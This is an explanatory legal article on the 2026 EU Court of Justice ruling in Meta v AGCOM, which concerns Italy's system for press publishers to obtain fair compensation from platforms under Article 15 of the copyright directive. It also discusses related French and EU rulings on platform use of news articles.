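# The 2026 EU Court of Justice ruling on Meta and payment to Italian news publishers

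## What the Court decided and how the case reached it

*Meta Platforms Ireland v AGCOM* (Case C-797/23) is a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, on national laws that entitle news publishers to payment when online platforms use their articles. The Court's Grand Chamber, made up of thirteen judges, delivered it on 12 May 2026 and held that EU law permits a system like Italy's. Under that system, publishers can obtain "fair compensation" (*equo compenso*) from platforms such as Facebook. Platforms must negotiate and hand over data, and the communications regulator, AGCOM, sets the criteria for payment and can specify an amount. "Platform" here means what EU law calls an "information society service provider", an online service such as a social network or a search engine.

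The permission comes with three conditions. The binding answer at the end of the judgment, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *CJEU Case C‑797/23 / Judgment* (2026), sets them out:

- Publishers must stay free to refuse a platform the use of their articles, or to allow it without charge.
- Platforms must face no payment that is unrelated to the use of those articles. One that neither uses them nor intends to owes nothing.
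- The duties and penalties that the law places on platforms must be proportionate.

The Court did not set a payment amount or decide the dispute between Meta and AGCOM. The dispute went back to the Regional Administrative Court for Lazio (the Lazio court), the Italian court that hears challenges to AGCOM's decisions. The Lazio court dismissed Meta's action in October 2026.

### The right that the EU created in 2019

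The central provision in the case is Article 15 of Directive 2019/790, the copyright directive that the EU adopted in April 2019. Article 15 requires member states to give press publishers the right to authorise or prohibit the online use of their publications by platforms. The right covers copying a publication and making it available to the public. Because the rule is in a directive, each state must write it into its own law but can choose how to do so.

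Lawyers call this an exclusive right. Its holder can forbid a use or allow it in advance, and can charge for permission. A mere claim to be paid would let the publisher charge for a use but not forbid it. Much of the litigation concerns which of the two Italy had created.

The right is narrow. It lasts two years from the 1 January after publication, so an article published in May 2026 is protected until the end of 2028. In *Conclusioni dell'avvocato generale Maciej Szpunar*, his opinion in the case, Szpunar (2025) notes that comparable rights related to copyright usually last fifty years. Szpunar is an Advocate General, a member of the Court who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges rule. Article 15 also applies only against platforms. Individual users may share articles privately or non-commercially, anyone may link to them, and the right does not cover single words or "very short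 extracts". The law does not say how many words a very short extract can have, which is awkward because platforms typically show a snippet (a headline, an image or a little of the text) beside a link.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026), explains why publishers were given a right of their own by pointing to a sharp fall in their revenues as readers changed their habits and online press review services and other digital channels began to compete with newspapers. Szpunar describes a substitution effect, in which platforms take readers from publishers because a user who has skimmed the news on a platform may never open the newspaper's own site. Large platforms also now collect much of the advertising money that used to go to the press. But platforms have an expansion effect too, bringing publishers readers who would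 not otherwise have come. Large titles suffer more from substitution, while small and local ones tend to gain from expansion.

In Szpunar's view, publishers depend on platforms more than platforms depend on publishers. Many readers now reach journalism only through platforms, so publishers need to be there, whereas platforms can do without news. This weakens Article 15, because a publisher that uses its right to forbid use of its content may lose more than the platform does. Germany and Spain had already tried national laws to help publishers, but Szpunar writes that these failed because of both legal problems and limited effectiveness. Critics attacked the EU's version too, and some compared it to the emperor's new clothes. Szpunar picks up the comparison to suggest that countries such as Italy have tried to give the EU law real substance.

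### What Italy added

Italy implemented the Article 15 right in a 2021 legislative decree, which added Article 43-bis to its copyright statute. The first paragraph of Article 43-bis grants publishers the exclusive right much as the directive describes it. Later paragraphs set out a related procedure that the directive does not mention.

Platforms must pay publishers fair compensation for online use. The two sides negotiate based on AGCOM's criteria, and the platform may not reduce the visibility of the publisher's content in search results during negotiations. If they don't agree on the amount within thirty days, either side can refer the matter to AGCOM, which has sixty days to decide which side's offer meets its criteria or, if neither does, to specify an amount itself. If the parties still don't sign a contract, either can go to the ordinary courts. Platforms must also supply the data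 needed to calculate the compensation, and one that fails to do so within thirty days of a request can be fined up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover.

The statute left AGCOM to set the criteria, which it adopted on 19 January 2023 as Decision 3/23/CONS (the AGCOM regulation). The calculation takes the platform's advertising revenue from a publisher's content, subtracts what the publisher earns from traffic the platform sends it, and applies a rate of up to 70 per cent to the remainder.

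Belgium, Czechia, Poland and, very recently, France have also brought public authorities into the bargaining or placed extra duties on platforms, according to *Rebalancing imbalances in the Digital Economy*, a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog. A judgment against Italy would have put those laws in doubt too.

### Meta's challenge

Meta Platforms Ireland, which operates Facebook in the EU, asked the Lazio court in 2023 to annul the AGCOM regulation. Three organisations intervened: FIEG, the federation of Italian newspaper publishers; GEDI, the publishing group behind *La Repubblica*; and SIAE, the Italian society of authors and publishers.

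Meta's main argument was that Article 15 creates only exclusive rights. On this view, a publisher may grant or refuse a licence, a platform may decline one, and the state may not intervene in the negotiation. Meta said Italy had instead created a right to be paid, which *Should Facebook pay newspapers?*, a note on the case by the law firm Canella Camaiora, describes as "a kind of news tax". Meta also invoked the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It argued that the duties on platforms and AGCOM's powers were disproportionate and made it less attractive for companies from other member states to offer services in Italy.

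The Italian government read the same statute differently. It said fair compensation was simply the price that a publisher and a platform negotiate for a licence. Szpunar remarks on how deep this disagreement about Italian law went, and notes that the Lazio court appeared to share Meta's reading.

Because of that doubt, the Lazio court paused the case and asked for a preliminary ruling, a procedure in which a national court puts questions about EU law to the Court of Justice and then applies the answer to the dispute. The Court of Justice interprets EU law, but only Italian judges can say what an Italian statute means. It therefore gave a conditional permission and told the Lazio court to check that Italian law meets the conditions. The answer also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, including those outside Italy.

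In the meantime, the Lazio court suspended the regulation at Meta's request. AGCOM, supported by FIEG, contested the suspension before the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, as L'Unione Sarda reported in *Fieg with Agcom at the Council of State*. By July 2025 AGCOM was applying the regulation to a claim that GEDI had brought against Meta. That claim was separate from Meta's challenge to the regulation.

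| Date | Meta's challenge to the regulation | GEDI's claim against Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2023 | AGCOM adopts the regulation; Meta sues later that year | |
| 11 September 2023 | | AGCOM notifies both companies that it is opening a procedure |
| 12 December 2023 | Lazio court decides to refer its questions, which reach Luxembourg on 21 December | |
| 10 February 2025 | Court of Justice holds its hearing | |
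| 10 July 2025 | Advocate General Szpunar gives his opinion | |
| July 2025 | | AGCOM decides on compensation for GEDI |
| 12 May 2026 | Court of Justice gives judgment | |
| October 2026 | Lazio court dismisses Meta's action | |

Twelve days after Szpunar's opinion, Meta asked the Court to reopen the oral stage. The judges refused because they saw no new fact that could be decisive, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026).

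### How the judges answered

The Lazio court had asked about compensation "in addition to" the exclusive rights in Article 15. The Court of Justice reworded the question and considered compensation in return for a publisher's authorisation. The change matters because member states may not alter the substance of the Article 15 right. A charge on top of the right would alter it, whereas charging for permission is how the holder of any exclusive right earns money from it. The requirements that publishers be able to refuse and that payment depend on use both follow from treating compensation as the price of permission.

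States have more freedom to regulate how publishers exercise the right. The Court accepted that states may intervene to make negotiations fair, because only the platforms know how much they earn from news content, which puts publishers in a weaker bargaining position. For this reason, the Court upheld the duties to negotiate, to disclose data and not to reduce the visibility of publishers' content, along with AGCOM's powers.

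The Court accepted part of Meta's remaining argument, which relied on the freedom to conduct a business. That freedom includes choosing whom to deal with and at what price, and the Court agreed that the data duty and its fines, the visibility rule and AGCOM's related powers all restrict it. Article 52 of the Charter allows such a restriction if the law provides for it, it leaves the essence of the freedom intact, and it is a necessary and proportionate way to serve a recognised public interest or protect the rights of others. The Court weighed the freedom against two other Charter rights, intellectual property and the freedom and pluralism of the media, and described the latter as one of the foundations of a democratic society.

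Based on that weighing, the Court found that the Italian measures appeared justified, but it left the final check on proportionality to the Lazio court. PPC Land reports that the 1 per cent ceiling on fines supported this finding because it lets a fine vary with the means of the company that pays it.

The Court confined its analysis to Article 15 and the Charter, and did not fully answer every issue raised. The Lazio court had cited a treaty article on state aid as if it concerned free competition, and the Court declared that part of the question inadmissible. Meta had also argued that Italy should have notified the European Commission of its rules in advance, and that under the EU's e-commerce directive a company established in Ireland should be subject to Irish rules.

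### An order to pay?

Many reports simplified the ruling. The Next Web reported in *Meta loses Italian publisher pay case at EU's top court* that Meta had failed to overturn an order to compensate publishers for snippets. The German technology site heise online wrote in the subtitle of *ECJ ruling on ancillary copyright* that Meta must pay for press content in Italy. The European Publishers Council encouraged this impression in *EPC Welcomes Landmark CJEU Ruling Protecting Publishers' Rights Against Tech Giants* (2026), saying that the Court had agreed with AGCOM that Meta should pay for snippets of news articles.

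Meta had challenged general rules for platforms and publishers, not an order to pay. Szpunar, following the Commission, describes the case as an abstract review of whether those rules were lawful. The Court's binding answer does not include a finding about snippets or an amount that Meta owes anyone.

L'Indipendente's *La Corte di giustizia dà ragione all'Italia* (2026) wrongly traces the whole case to AGCOM's decision of July 2025 in favour of GEDI. The Lazio court had sent its questions to Luxembourg about nineteen months before that decision. The GEDI decision, AGCOM's *Delibera 180/25/CONS* (2025), closed a separate procedure in which AGCOM had invited Meta to make its own offer. Di Giorgi (2026), who works at AGCOM and has no obvious reason to play down its powers, writes in *Meta v. AGCOM* that any figure the authority calculates does not legally bind the parties and serves as a benchmark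 for their negotiations.

The judgment still matters to publishers. It was the Court's first interpretation of Article 15, and it rejected Meta's argument that the directive leaves no room for a regulator. Meta stressed the conditions. Its spokesperson, quoted in Daily Compass's *Equo compenso, gli editori vincono la loro battaglia contro Meta*, correctly said the Court had confirmed that Article 15 grants an exclusive right and that platforms owe nothing when they do not use press publications.

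Eleonora Rosati also thought it premature to talk of a victory over Big Tech. In *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*, published on the intellectual property blog IPKat on the day of the judgment, Rosati (2026) wrote that Italy could "not necessarily" consider its system safe, since this depended on whether the Lazio court could read Article 43-bis in line with the conditions.

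Five months later the Lazio court upheld the regulation, finding the Italian rules consistent with both EU law and the Italian constitution, according to il Giornale's *Fieg* (2026). The ruling confirmed a procedure for claiming payment but did not guarantee that publishers would be paid. In the same article, FIEG's president, Andrea Riffeser Monti, welcomed the decision and hoped that the right would now find "full and effective" application.

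A publisher that wants to start that procedure against Facebook faces an immediate obstacle because compensation depends on use by the platform, and users post most of the content on Facebook. Szpunar thought that Facebook itself uses the articles its algorithms recommend. The Court did not address this point, as Wolters Kluwer notes with some regret.

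## Showing that the platform uses the articles

To claim fair compensation, a publisher must show that the platform itself uses its articles in a way that Article 15 reserves to publishers. It is not enough that people read and discuss the articles on Facebook. The reserved acts are making a publication available to the public and reproducing it. Under the EU's 2001 copyright directive, reproduction includes any copy of all or part of the publication, even a temporary one. The publisher must also be based in an EU member state.

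These definitions are broad, and almost anything a social network does with an article involves some kind of copying. Disputes therefore tend to be about whether an exclusion applies and whether the platform or one of its users performed the act.

### "Use or intend to use"

In the Court of Justice's binding answer, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces, the duties to negotiate, preserve visibility and supply data fall on platforms that "use or intend to use" press publications. As Rosati explains, a platform that does neither has none of these duties. Meta therefore has good reason to dispute use at the start, since winning on that point would spare it negotiation and disclosure as well as payment.

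A publisher may need the platform's data to show how the platform uses its articles, but the platform owes the data only if it uses the articles. The publisher can partly get around this problem by collecting its own evidence. The law firm Canella Camaiora advises publishers to document which content the platform used, in what form, for how long and with what potential economic value, and warns that it is not enough to say that news circulates on Facebook.

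The words "intend to use" are there because an exclusive right requires a platform to get permission before displaying articles, so Szpunar considers it natural that the duty to negotiate covers planned uses. In his view, however, Italy could not make a platform negotiate over uses it does not plan, or require it to carry news.

Some services can hardly deny that they use press articles. Szpunar thinks it fair to presume that a search engine uses the publications that appear in its results. Article 43-bis also names media-monitoring and press-review companies, whose business is to supply clients with press content. Use is harder to show for social networks because someone other than the platform usually posts the article.

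### What Article 15 leaves free

The freedom to link to articles applies even when a platform earns money from the page containing the link, but it covers only the link itself. Canella Camaiora argues that when Facebook turns a web address into a preview with a headline, an image and some of the text, whether an exclusion still applies depends on what the preview reproduces.

Szpunar observes that the exclusion for single words and very short extracts does not seem to apply to other rights related to copyright. For example, the Court of Justice held in 2019 that record producers can object even to a very short sample of a recording if listeners can recognise it.

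The directive does not set a word limit for very short extracts, and the Court did not set one either. The reason is in recital 58, one of the numbered introductory paragraphs that guide the directive's interpretation. The EU legislature excluded very short extracts from the publishers' right because it thought their use would not necessarily undermine publishers' investment in journalism. But it was also concerned about services that aggregate news on a massive scale, so under the recital, courts must interpret the exclusion so that the right remains effective.

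A word limit would serve that purpose badly. Many readers will need nothing more than the seven-word headline "Council closes river bridge for six months". The first forty words of a long investigation may give them very little information and make them want to read on. A fixed limit would also let a platform take the permitted number of words from every article in the country.

Canella Camaiora therefore treats the possibility that a preview replaces the article as a relevant factor, but not an automatic test. Italy's legislature went somewhat further in Article 43-bis, which defines a very short extract as any portion that does not remove the reader's need to consult the whole article. This definition follows the logic of recital 58, but it is hard to apply because whether a preview meets it depends on the article and on what the reader wants from it. A platform that shows millions of previews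 cannot easily assess each one, and a publisher cannot be sure in advance how a court would classify them.

The photographer or an agency may hold separate rights in an article's photographs, and Article 15 leaves those rights intact. A platform that displays a photo beside a link may therefore need permission for the photo even if the accompanying text is short enough to use without permission.

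Article 15 does not apply to individual users whose sharing is either private or non-commercial. Szpunar explains that sharing is private when only a restricted circle of people can see the post, and non-commercial when it is unconnected to any profit-making activity of the person sharing it. A reader who posts an article publicly for no gain is therefore protected from an Article 15 claim, as is one who sends it to family members.

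The general exceptions to copyright in the 2001 directive, such as the one for quotation, also apply to press publications. For Facebook, the exclusion for individuals matters most, because individuals share much of what appears there.

### When users post the articles

A platform can use this exclusion to argue that it owes publishers nothing. Its users choose and post the articles, and the law exempts those users. The platform could then claim that it only hosts what they post and does not use the articles itself.

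The Court of Justice asked the parties about this problem at the hearing in February 2025. Szpunar thought the discussion had revealed some misunderstandings and devoted several paragraphs of his opinion to how Article 15 applies to social networks.

Szpunar accepted the first part of the defence, agreeing that private or non-commercial sharing by users falls outside the publishers' right. But he argued that Facebook is more than a passive place where users exchange content. Its algorithms select items for people according to their presumed interests, even when they haven't searched for the items and no other user has suggested them. He concluded that Facebook is a content provider in its own right, unusual only in that it neither creates nor buys its content. Because Meta makes these recommendations itself, it needs the publisher's permission when the recommended item is a press publication.

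The argument's main strength is that it relies on conduct by the platform that cannot be attributed to any user. If a reader shares an article with forty friends and the platform then recommends it to forty thousand strangers, the reader did not choose that wider audience. The argument also fits the purpose of Article 15, because such recommendations help the platform hold people's attention and sell advertising.

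Szpunar does not explain, however, whether a recommendation counts as reproduction or as making available. Meta could reply that the user made the article available by posting it, and that the algorithm only points more people towards it. Szpunar's reasoning also does not cover posts that one user sends to another. He excludes articles that publishers post themselves, because he presumes that those publishers have consented to the platform's usual uses.

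The Court probably did not adopt this part of the opinion. Rosati writes that the Grand Chamber "substantially endorsed" Szpunar's approach overall, and the condition that payment must relate to use closely follows his wording. But the binding answer refers only to platforms that use publications. It does not define when a platform does so, or mention user uploads or algorithms. Saltarelli (2026), in *Diritti degli editori stampa e piattaforme digitali*, also concludes that the judgment leaves open whether platforms use articles that their users upload or share.

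Rosati calls this a fundamental question and expects it to lead to litigation in several member states. She sees an obvious parallel with earlier disputes over whether video platforms are directly liable for what their users upload. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the Court held that a platform does not itself communicate illegally uploaded works to the public unless it does more than provide the platform, for example by leaving up a video it knows is infringing. Applied to news, this approach would help Meta where it only hosts a post, but a court would have to decide whether recommending the post goes further. The parallel is imperfect because a reader who shares an article non-commercially does not infringe Article 15, so there may be no infringement for the platform to know about.

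The Lazio court also did not need to resolve the issue to dismiss Meta's challenge to the general rules, but the issue is more pressing in individual claims. According to AGCOM's *Delibera n. 180/25/CONS* (2025), in the procedure between GEDI and Meta, AGCOM asked Meta in April 2024 what shares of editorial content on Facebook and Instagram came from publishers and from users. Meta challenged the request, and the Lazio court annulled it that October. In a revised request sent before the annulment, AGCOM asked about the views and advertising revenue connected with GEDI's publications but, according to its own summary, no longer asked for this breakdown.

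Other social networks face similar claims. AGCOM's *Delibera 321/25/CONS* (2025) concerns GEDI's December 2023 application over the use of its articles by LinkedIn, where users also post much of the content.

### The French rulings against X

French judges have taken a firmer position than the Court of Justice. On 25 September 2025 the Paris Court of Appeal decided two cases brought against X, formerly Twitter, one by the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) and the other by several major newspaper publishers. *Paris Court of Appeal clarifies platforms’ obligations under Article 15 DSM Directive* (Mariez and Godfrin, 2026) describes how the court dealt with the argument that only X's users use press content.

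The court looked at the platform's economic role. X organises, displays and monetises press content for people in France, and gains commercially from having it on its service. On this view, the test is whether the platform exploits an article, regardless of who uploaded it. This goes further than Szpunar's argument, which depends on the algorithm recommending something that the user did not seek and nobody else had suggested.

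X also argued that if an exclusion exempts a user's post, the platform hosting it should be exempt too. The court held that the exclusion for private or non-commercial use applies only to individuals, and that a commercial platform cannot rely on it. It accepted that very short extracts remain free to use in principle, but not where this would make the publishers' right ineffective. In particular, it refused to apply the exclusion to posts that combine a link with a thumbnail image or an identifiable reproduction of the content, even when an individual user wrote them.

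The court also rejected X's other defences. It did not accept that publishers had licensed their content by agreeing to X's terms of service, an argument that matters mainly for articles that publishers post themselves. It dismissed several objections based on EU law, including two, on advance notification and the country of establishment, that Meta also raised in Luxembourg.

The rulings give publishers a detailed answer to the "only our users" defence, but they came at an early stage. AFP and the newspapers had brought summary proceedings to obtain data from X, and the court did not decide whether X owed them anything. It upheld orders to disclose the data needed to assess payment, but limited the order in AFP's case to data X had. The French publishers therefore did not have to establish liability before seeing the figures, which offers a way out of the circular position described above.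 In January 2026 the first-instance court ordered X to pay €170,000 in penalties for failing to comply in the AFP case.

Mariez and Godfrin find the Paris court's reasoning on use significant but debatable. They point out that Article 15 concerns acts by online services, and that a service does not obviously perform such an act whenever it profits from what a user has done. They also note that the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, limits a platform's liability for users' posts that it does not know to be illegal. The Paris court did not explain how this protection fits with the publishers' right. Mariez and Godfrin expected the Court of Justice to clarify some of these matters, partly through the Meta case. Its judgment eight months later neither confirmed nor contradicted the Paris court's view of use, and an Italian court is free to disagree with that view.

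### The June 2026 ruling on algorithms

On 16 June 2026, five weeks after the Meta judgment, the Court of Justice dealt more directly with this subject in a case unrelated to the press (Case C-188/24, joined with C-190/24). The case concerned French measures that required age checks on pornographic websites and restricted driving apps from passing on users' alerts about certain roadside checks. One question was whether a service could escape liability because its users had supplied the information.

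EU law exempts "hosting" providers from liability for what they store for users, provided that they neither know of the information nor control it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Information society services* (2026), a provider exercises control, and so loses the exemption, if it uses an algorithm to determine under what conditions, how and in what order of priority the information reaches others.

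The law firm Potter Clarkson's note *CJEU rules on hosting defence for EU platforms* adds that this is so whether or not a human intervenes. The Court made an exception for merely categorising and indexing information to make it more accessible. It is unclear how far that exception extends, and Potter Clarkson expects later cases will have to settle it.

The June ruling clearly resembles Szpunar's argument, because the Court treated an algorithm's choices as the provider's own conduct even though users had supplied the material. Publishers will no doubt cite the ruling against Meta, but it is only an analogy. The hosting exemption protects a platform from liability that arises under some other law, so losing the exemption does not establish that the platform has infringed anything. A publisher would still have to prove that Meta reproduced its article or made it available to the public, and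 the ruling concerned neither act.

The ruling is more directly useful against the objection that Mariez and Godfrin raised about the protection for users' posts. A platform that ranks and recommends posts by algorithm may not qualify for that protection. The Court was interpreting the older e-commerce directive, but the Digital Services Act kept the directive's hosting rule in very similar terms, so courts will probably interpret the two rules similarly.

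Moving the June test into Article 15 would also cover far more articles than Szpunar's argument, which applies only to items that nobody requested or shared. The June test covers the order in which posts appear, and Facebook's algorithms also order posts from friends. A national court that equated control with use could find that Meta uses nearly every article in a person's feed. Nothing in the Meta judgment suggests that the Court intended such a broad result.

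A ruling of 16 July 2026 also went against a platform that claimed the exemption for neutral hosts, but it helps publishers less. L'Indipendente's *YouTube perde lo scudo* (2026) reports that YouTube could not use the exemption for videos promoting gambling, over which AGCOM had fined it €750,000. YouTube had reviewed the creators' videos before signing commercial partnerships with them, so it knew what the videos contained. Meta does not normally review a news article in this way before a reader posts it.

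### One article in four forms

Suppose an Italian newspaper publishes the bridge story, with a photo, in May 2026. The newspaper does not post it on Facebook, but individual readers do, for no commercial purpose. The table treats the reader and Meta separately because an exclusion that protects the reader does not necessarily protect Meta.

| What appears on Facebook | The reader who posts it | Meta |
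|---|---|---|
| The web address alone | Excluded | Excluded |
| A link with the headline and photo | Excluded | Unsettled |
| The full text, shared by a friend with a small private group | Excluded | Unsettled, but Szpunar's reasoning favours Meta |
| A public post with the full text, recommended to a stranger | Excluded | Covered according to Szpunar; the Court has not decided |

Article 15 does not protect publishers against hyperlinks, whoever displays them, so Facebook does not have to pay for a bare link even if its algorithms recommend it to a million people. Szpunar's argument about recommendation therefore does not apply to bare links.

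The link with a headline and photo is probably the most important case in practice, and the status of both the headline and the photo is uncertain. Meta could say that the seven-word headline is a very short extract. The newspaper could answer that those words convey the whole story and that the photo is not a short extract. The Paris court's approach supports the newspaper.

The next question would be who used the material. If the reader pasted only a web address and Facebook's software assembled the preview, the newspaper can argue that Meta made the copy itself. That argument would not depend on whether an algorithm later recommended the post.

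The friend who shares the article privately with the group owes nothing. Facebook's algorithms may decide how high the post appears in each member's feed, but another user proposed the article, and Szpunar's account of Facebook as an independent content provider does not cover that. Meta's position is less secure under the French rulings, because the Paris court would not let a platform rely on an exclusion meant for individuals.

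The recommended post gives the newspaper its best claim. The text is far too long to count as a very short extract, and the stranger who sees it did not search for it or receive it from a friend. If a court accepts Szpunar's view, Meta needed permission. The newspaper may still struggle to prove the facts, because each person's feed is different. It can take a screenshot of the post, but only Meta knows how many people its algorithms showed it to.

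## Deciding whether to refuse, license free or ask for payment

A newspaper that can show Facebook uses its articles can refuse permission, give it for free, or ask for payment. A paper that depends on subscriptions may refuse because it wants to keep its full articles on its own site. A small local title that gains readers from Facebook may prefer to charge nothing, while a large publisher that loses readers to the platform will usually want money.

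Italy's procedure applies only when a publisher asks for payment. Canella Camaiora reads the judgment to mean that the duties to negotiate, supply data and preserve visibility make sense only if the platform uses or intends to use the articles and the publisher wants a paid licence. A publisher that refuses to license relies only on its exclusive right. Meta must then limit itself to uses that Article 15 leaves free, such as bare links, and the publisher can ask a court to stop any use beyond those.

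The Court of Justice approved the Italian system on the understanding that publishers can still refuse permission, license free or ask for payment. A platform could use any article and pay afterwards if publishers could not refuse. If they could not license free, platforms would owe money even to publishers that did not want it, which is close to the "news tax" that Meta complained of. A 2014 Spanish law removed the options to refuse and to license free for short fragments of news. It let aggregators show the fragments without permission and gave publishers a claim to payment that they could not waive.

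Recital 82 of the 2019 directive protects rightholders' freedom to license their works free of charge. Szpunar was not certain that the recital covers press publishers, but he thought it made no difference, because a right to forbid does not include a right to payment that the holder cannot give up.

This freedom has a disadvantage for publishers as a group. A platform that gets news free from some titles has less reason to pay the others, and it may press them to give in. Wolters Kluwer points out that the Court did not address platforms that stop showing a publisher's content to get it free or cheaply.

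### Meta's argument that Italy changed the right

Meta's case against the Italian law had four steps:

1. Article 15 gives publishers the exclusive rights set out in Articles 2 and 3(2) of the 2001 copyright directive.
2. The holder of an exclusive right deals with a would-be user by contract. The holder may ask for money and the user may walk away, but public authorities take no part.
3. Article 43-bis tells platforms to pay fair compensation for online use and lets AGCOM name the amount, which amounts to a right to be paid.
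4. A right to be paid is different from a right to forbid, so Italy has changed the right that the directive told it to create.

Meta loses little by defending publishers' power to forbid the use of their work if most publishers cannot afford to use that power.

Szpunar agreed with much of the argument. He wrote that, under settled case law, a state cannot take away a rightholder's power to decide before each use, even in exchange for money, unless EU law provides an exception. States may change how rightholders give permission, for example through collective management or a presumption of consent that the holder can rebut, but consent must still precede use.

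He disagreed with Meta about the role of public authorities. He argued that the EU legislature could have added press publishers to the lists of rightholders in the 2001 directive if it had wanted only another ordinary right of this kind. This argument is not very strong, since the legislature needed a separate article anyway to limit the right to online use by platforms.

Szpunar's argument from purpose is better. He says Article 15 is meant to create conditions in which platforms actually use the articles and publishers collect a fair share of the proceeds, not just to let publishers block unpaid use. A right that publishers cannot afford to exercise does not achieve this, so he concluded that states need wide discretion to support the right with measures beyond the usual ones for enforcing copyright.

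### What EU law fixes and what it leaves to member states

The Court agreed with Meta in principle and held that states cannot replace the exclusive rights in Article 15 with "a mere right to compensation" that would let publishers collect money for a use but not prohibit it (paragraph 62 of the judgment, quoted by Rosati). Rosati explains that Article 15(1) is a full harmonisation measure, meaning that every member state must give publishers the same rights and may not redefine them.

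But full harmonisation covers only the content of the rights. The directive does not say how a publisher can get an unwilling platform to agree to a licence, and the Court left states discretion over that. According to PPC Land, the Court reasoned that Article 15 protects the effective exercise of publishers' rights as well as their enjoyment, and accepted that some differences between national systems are inherent in EU copyright law as it stands.

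| Fixed by EU law | Open to national choice, within limits |
|---|---|
| Platforms need permission before they copy an article or make it available | Whether platforms must negotiate |
| Publishers may refuse permission or give it free | Whether platforms must supply data, and the fines if they do not |
| Links, single words and very short extracts fall outside the right | Whether platforms must preserve visibility during negotiations |
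| The right lasts two years | Whether a regulator sets criteria and names an amount |

Member states may not alter the scope of the right. Italy's definition of a very short extract concerns that scope, so Italian courts will have to interpret the definition in line with the directive. The Court had no occasion to discuss this point.

National choices must also serve the directive's aims. The *Monthly Case Law Digest May 2026* (2026), a summary of recent judgments of the EU courts, identifies two of them. The directive as a whole is meant to achieve a fair and well-functioning market for copyright with a high level of protection, and Article 15 is meant to ease licensing and help publishers recoup their investments. In the Court's view, the Italian duties on data and visibility serve both aims because they help a publisher decide freely, and with the relevant information, whether to license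 and at what price.

A state cannot avoid EU scrutiny by describing its extra rules as purely national. The Belgian government had questioned whether the Charter applied, since some of the Italian measures seemed to fall outside the directive. Extracts published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights show that the Court held it did, because Italy had adopted Article 43-bis to implement Article 15.

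The Court did not find that Italy had turned publishers' exclusive right into a right to be paid, because publishers may already require whatever payment they think appropriate in return for permission.

The Court rejected part of Meta's complaint about its freedom to conduct a business for the same reason. The *Digest* reports that compensation that the two sides freely agree on does not restrict that freedom at all. The Court noted that both sides remain free not to sign a contract, even though AGCOM has a role in setting the amount. This part of the reasoning would fail if Italian law made AGCOM's figure binding on a platform that no longer wanted the articles.

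### Why "fair compensation" caused doubt

The eighth paragraph of Article 43-bis says that platforms pay publishers fair compensation for online use. It does not mention permission, and the term "fair compensation" suggests that none is needed. The Italian text of the 2001 directive uses the same words, *equo compenso*, for what rightholders receive when people copy works for private use, which they cannot forbid. Szpunar thought the Italian legislature had chosen the term badly, because it suggests a claim to money without any power to object.

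He resolved this difficulty by reading the eighth paragraph together with the rest of the article. The first paragraph grants publishers exclusive rights, and the ninth describes the negotiation as leading to a contract to use those rights. Nothing in the article appears to stop a publisher from refusing a licence or giving one away. On this reading, which the Italian government also defended, fair compensation is a licence fee, and the word "fair" expresses the legislature's view of what the fee should be.

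The weakness of this reading is that it relies partly on Article 43-bis not forbidding free licences, even though the provisions that Szpunar analysed do not expressly allow them.

Italian courts choose between the two readings, but EU law limits their choice. National courts must interpret domestic law in line with a directive as far as they can, which Rosati calls the *Marleasing* principle, after a 1990 judgment. If the wording of Article 43-bis allows both Meta's reading and the government's, the Lazio court must adopt the one that lets publishers refuse a licence or grant one for free.

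The duty does not require judges to contradict the clear words of a statute. If a law ordered platforms to pay "even where the publisher has waived payment", judges could not interpret it as allowing free licensing, but Article 43-bis contains nothing so explicit.

When the Lazio court found the Italian rules consistent with EU law in October 2026, it must therefore have accepted that publishers can still refuse a licence, grant one free or ask for payment. Meta could also rely on this interpretation. If a publisher later demanded fair compensation for a period in which Meta had declined a licence and stopped using the articles, Meta could argue that the demand conflicts with the interpretation under which the court upheld the rules.

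### How Meta and the publishers read the judgment

Meta's public comment made two points that are also in the judgment, that publishers have an exclusive right and that no payment is due without use. Meta said little about the duties that the Court upheld. The exclusive right is also less convenient for Meta than the company implied, because a publisher can seek to stop an unlicensed use instead of accepting a fee.

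The publishers' associations emphasised payment. *European Press Publishers Welcome Landmark EU Court Judgment on Fair Remuneration* (2026), which the European magazine association EMMA issued with two newspaper bodies, welcomed the judgment for upholding the right of member states "to require fair remuneration" and said that robust national legislation on fair compensation "fully aligns with EU law". In Italy, FIEG's Riffeser Monti said that editorial content has economic and democratic value and that others may not use it without appropriate payment, according to stol.it's *EuGH faire Vergütung an Verlage rechtens*.

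These statements go further than the ruling. The binding answer allows a state to give publishers a right to remuneration "in return for the authorisation" to use their articles. It does not allow a state to require payment where the publisher has agreed to free use. Wolters Kluwer concludes that platforms have no general obligation to pay publishers. Riffeser Monti's remark is true of publishers that ask for payment, but not of those that allow free use.

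The claim that such laws fully align with EU law was also premature in May, although the Lazio court's later decision supports it for Italy. Courts in other countries would have to examine their own laws, which may be worded differently.

The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), a Council of Europe body that follows media law, also called the judgment an important endorsement of the Italian model. But it explained that AGCOM's involvement evens out bargaining power while leaving the negotiations under private law. This explanation is closer to the Court's reasoning because it treats payment as the result of a contract.

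Meta's summary described the legal nature of the payment more accurately than the publishers' summaries did. However, the conditions it summarized were attached to a system that survived the ruling, even though Meta had asked the Lazio court to strike it down.

### Publishers that post their own articles

A publisher can give permission without negotiating. Many newspapers post their own articles on their Facebook pages after accepting the platform's terms of service, the standard contract for using it.

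In point 30 of his opinion, Szpunar wrote that these publishers cannot claim payment under Article 15 for the articles they post, or for what Facebook later does with them within its terms. He reasoned that because the right is exclusive, a publisher who could have kept an article off Facebook but chose to post it should be presumed to accept the uses described in the terms. Facebook would therefore already have permission for its algorithms to recommend an article that the newspaper had posted, but would need permission for one that a reader had uploaded.

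Suppose the newspaper with the bridge story posts it on its own Facebook page, and a reader pastes the full text into a public post. On Szpunar's reasoning, the newspaper has licensed Facebook's use of the first post for free. It can argue that it never agreed to the second, since the reader could not give permission on its behalf. A claim for compensation would have to separate the two kinds of post, and a newspaper that posts everything it publishes may have little left to claim for.

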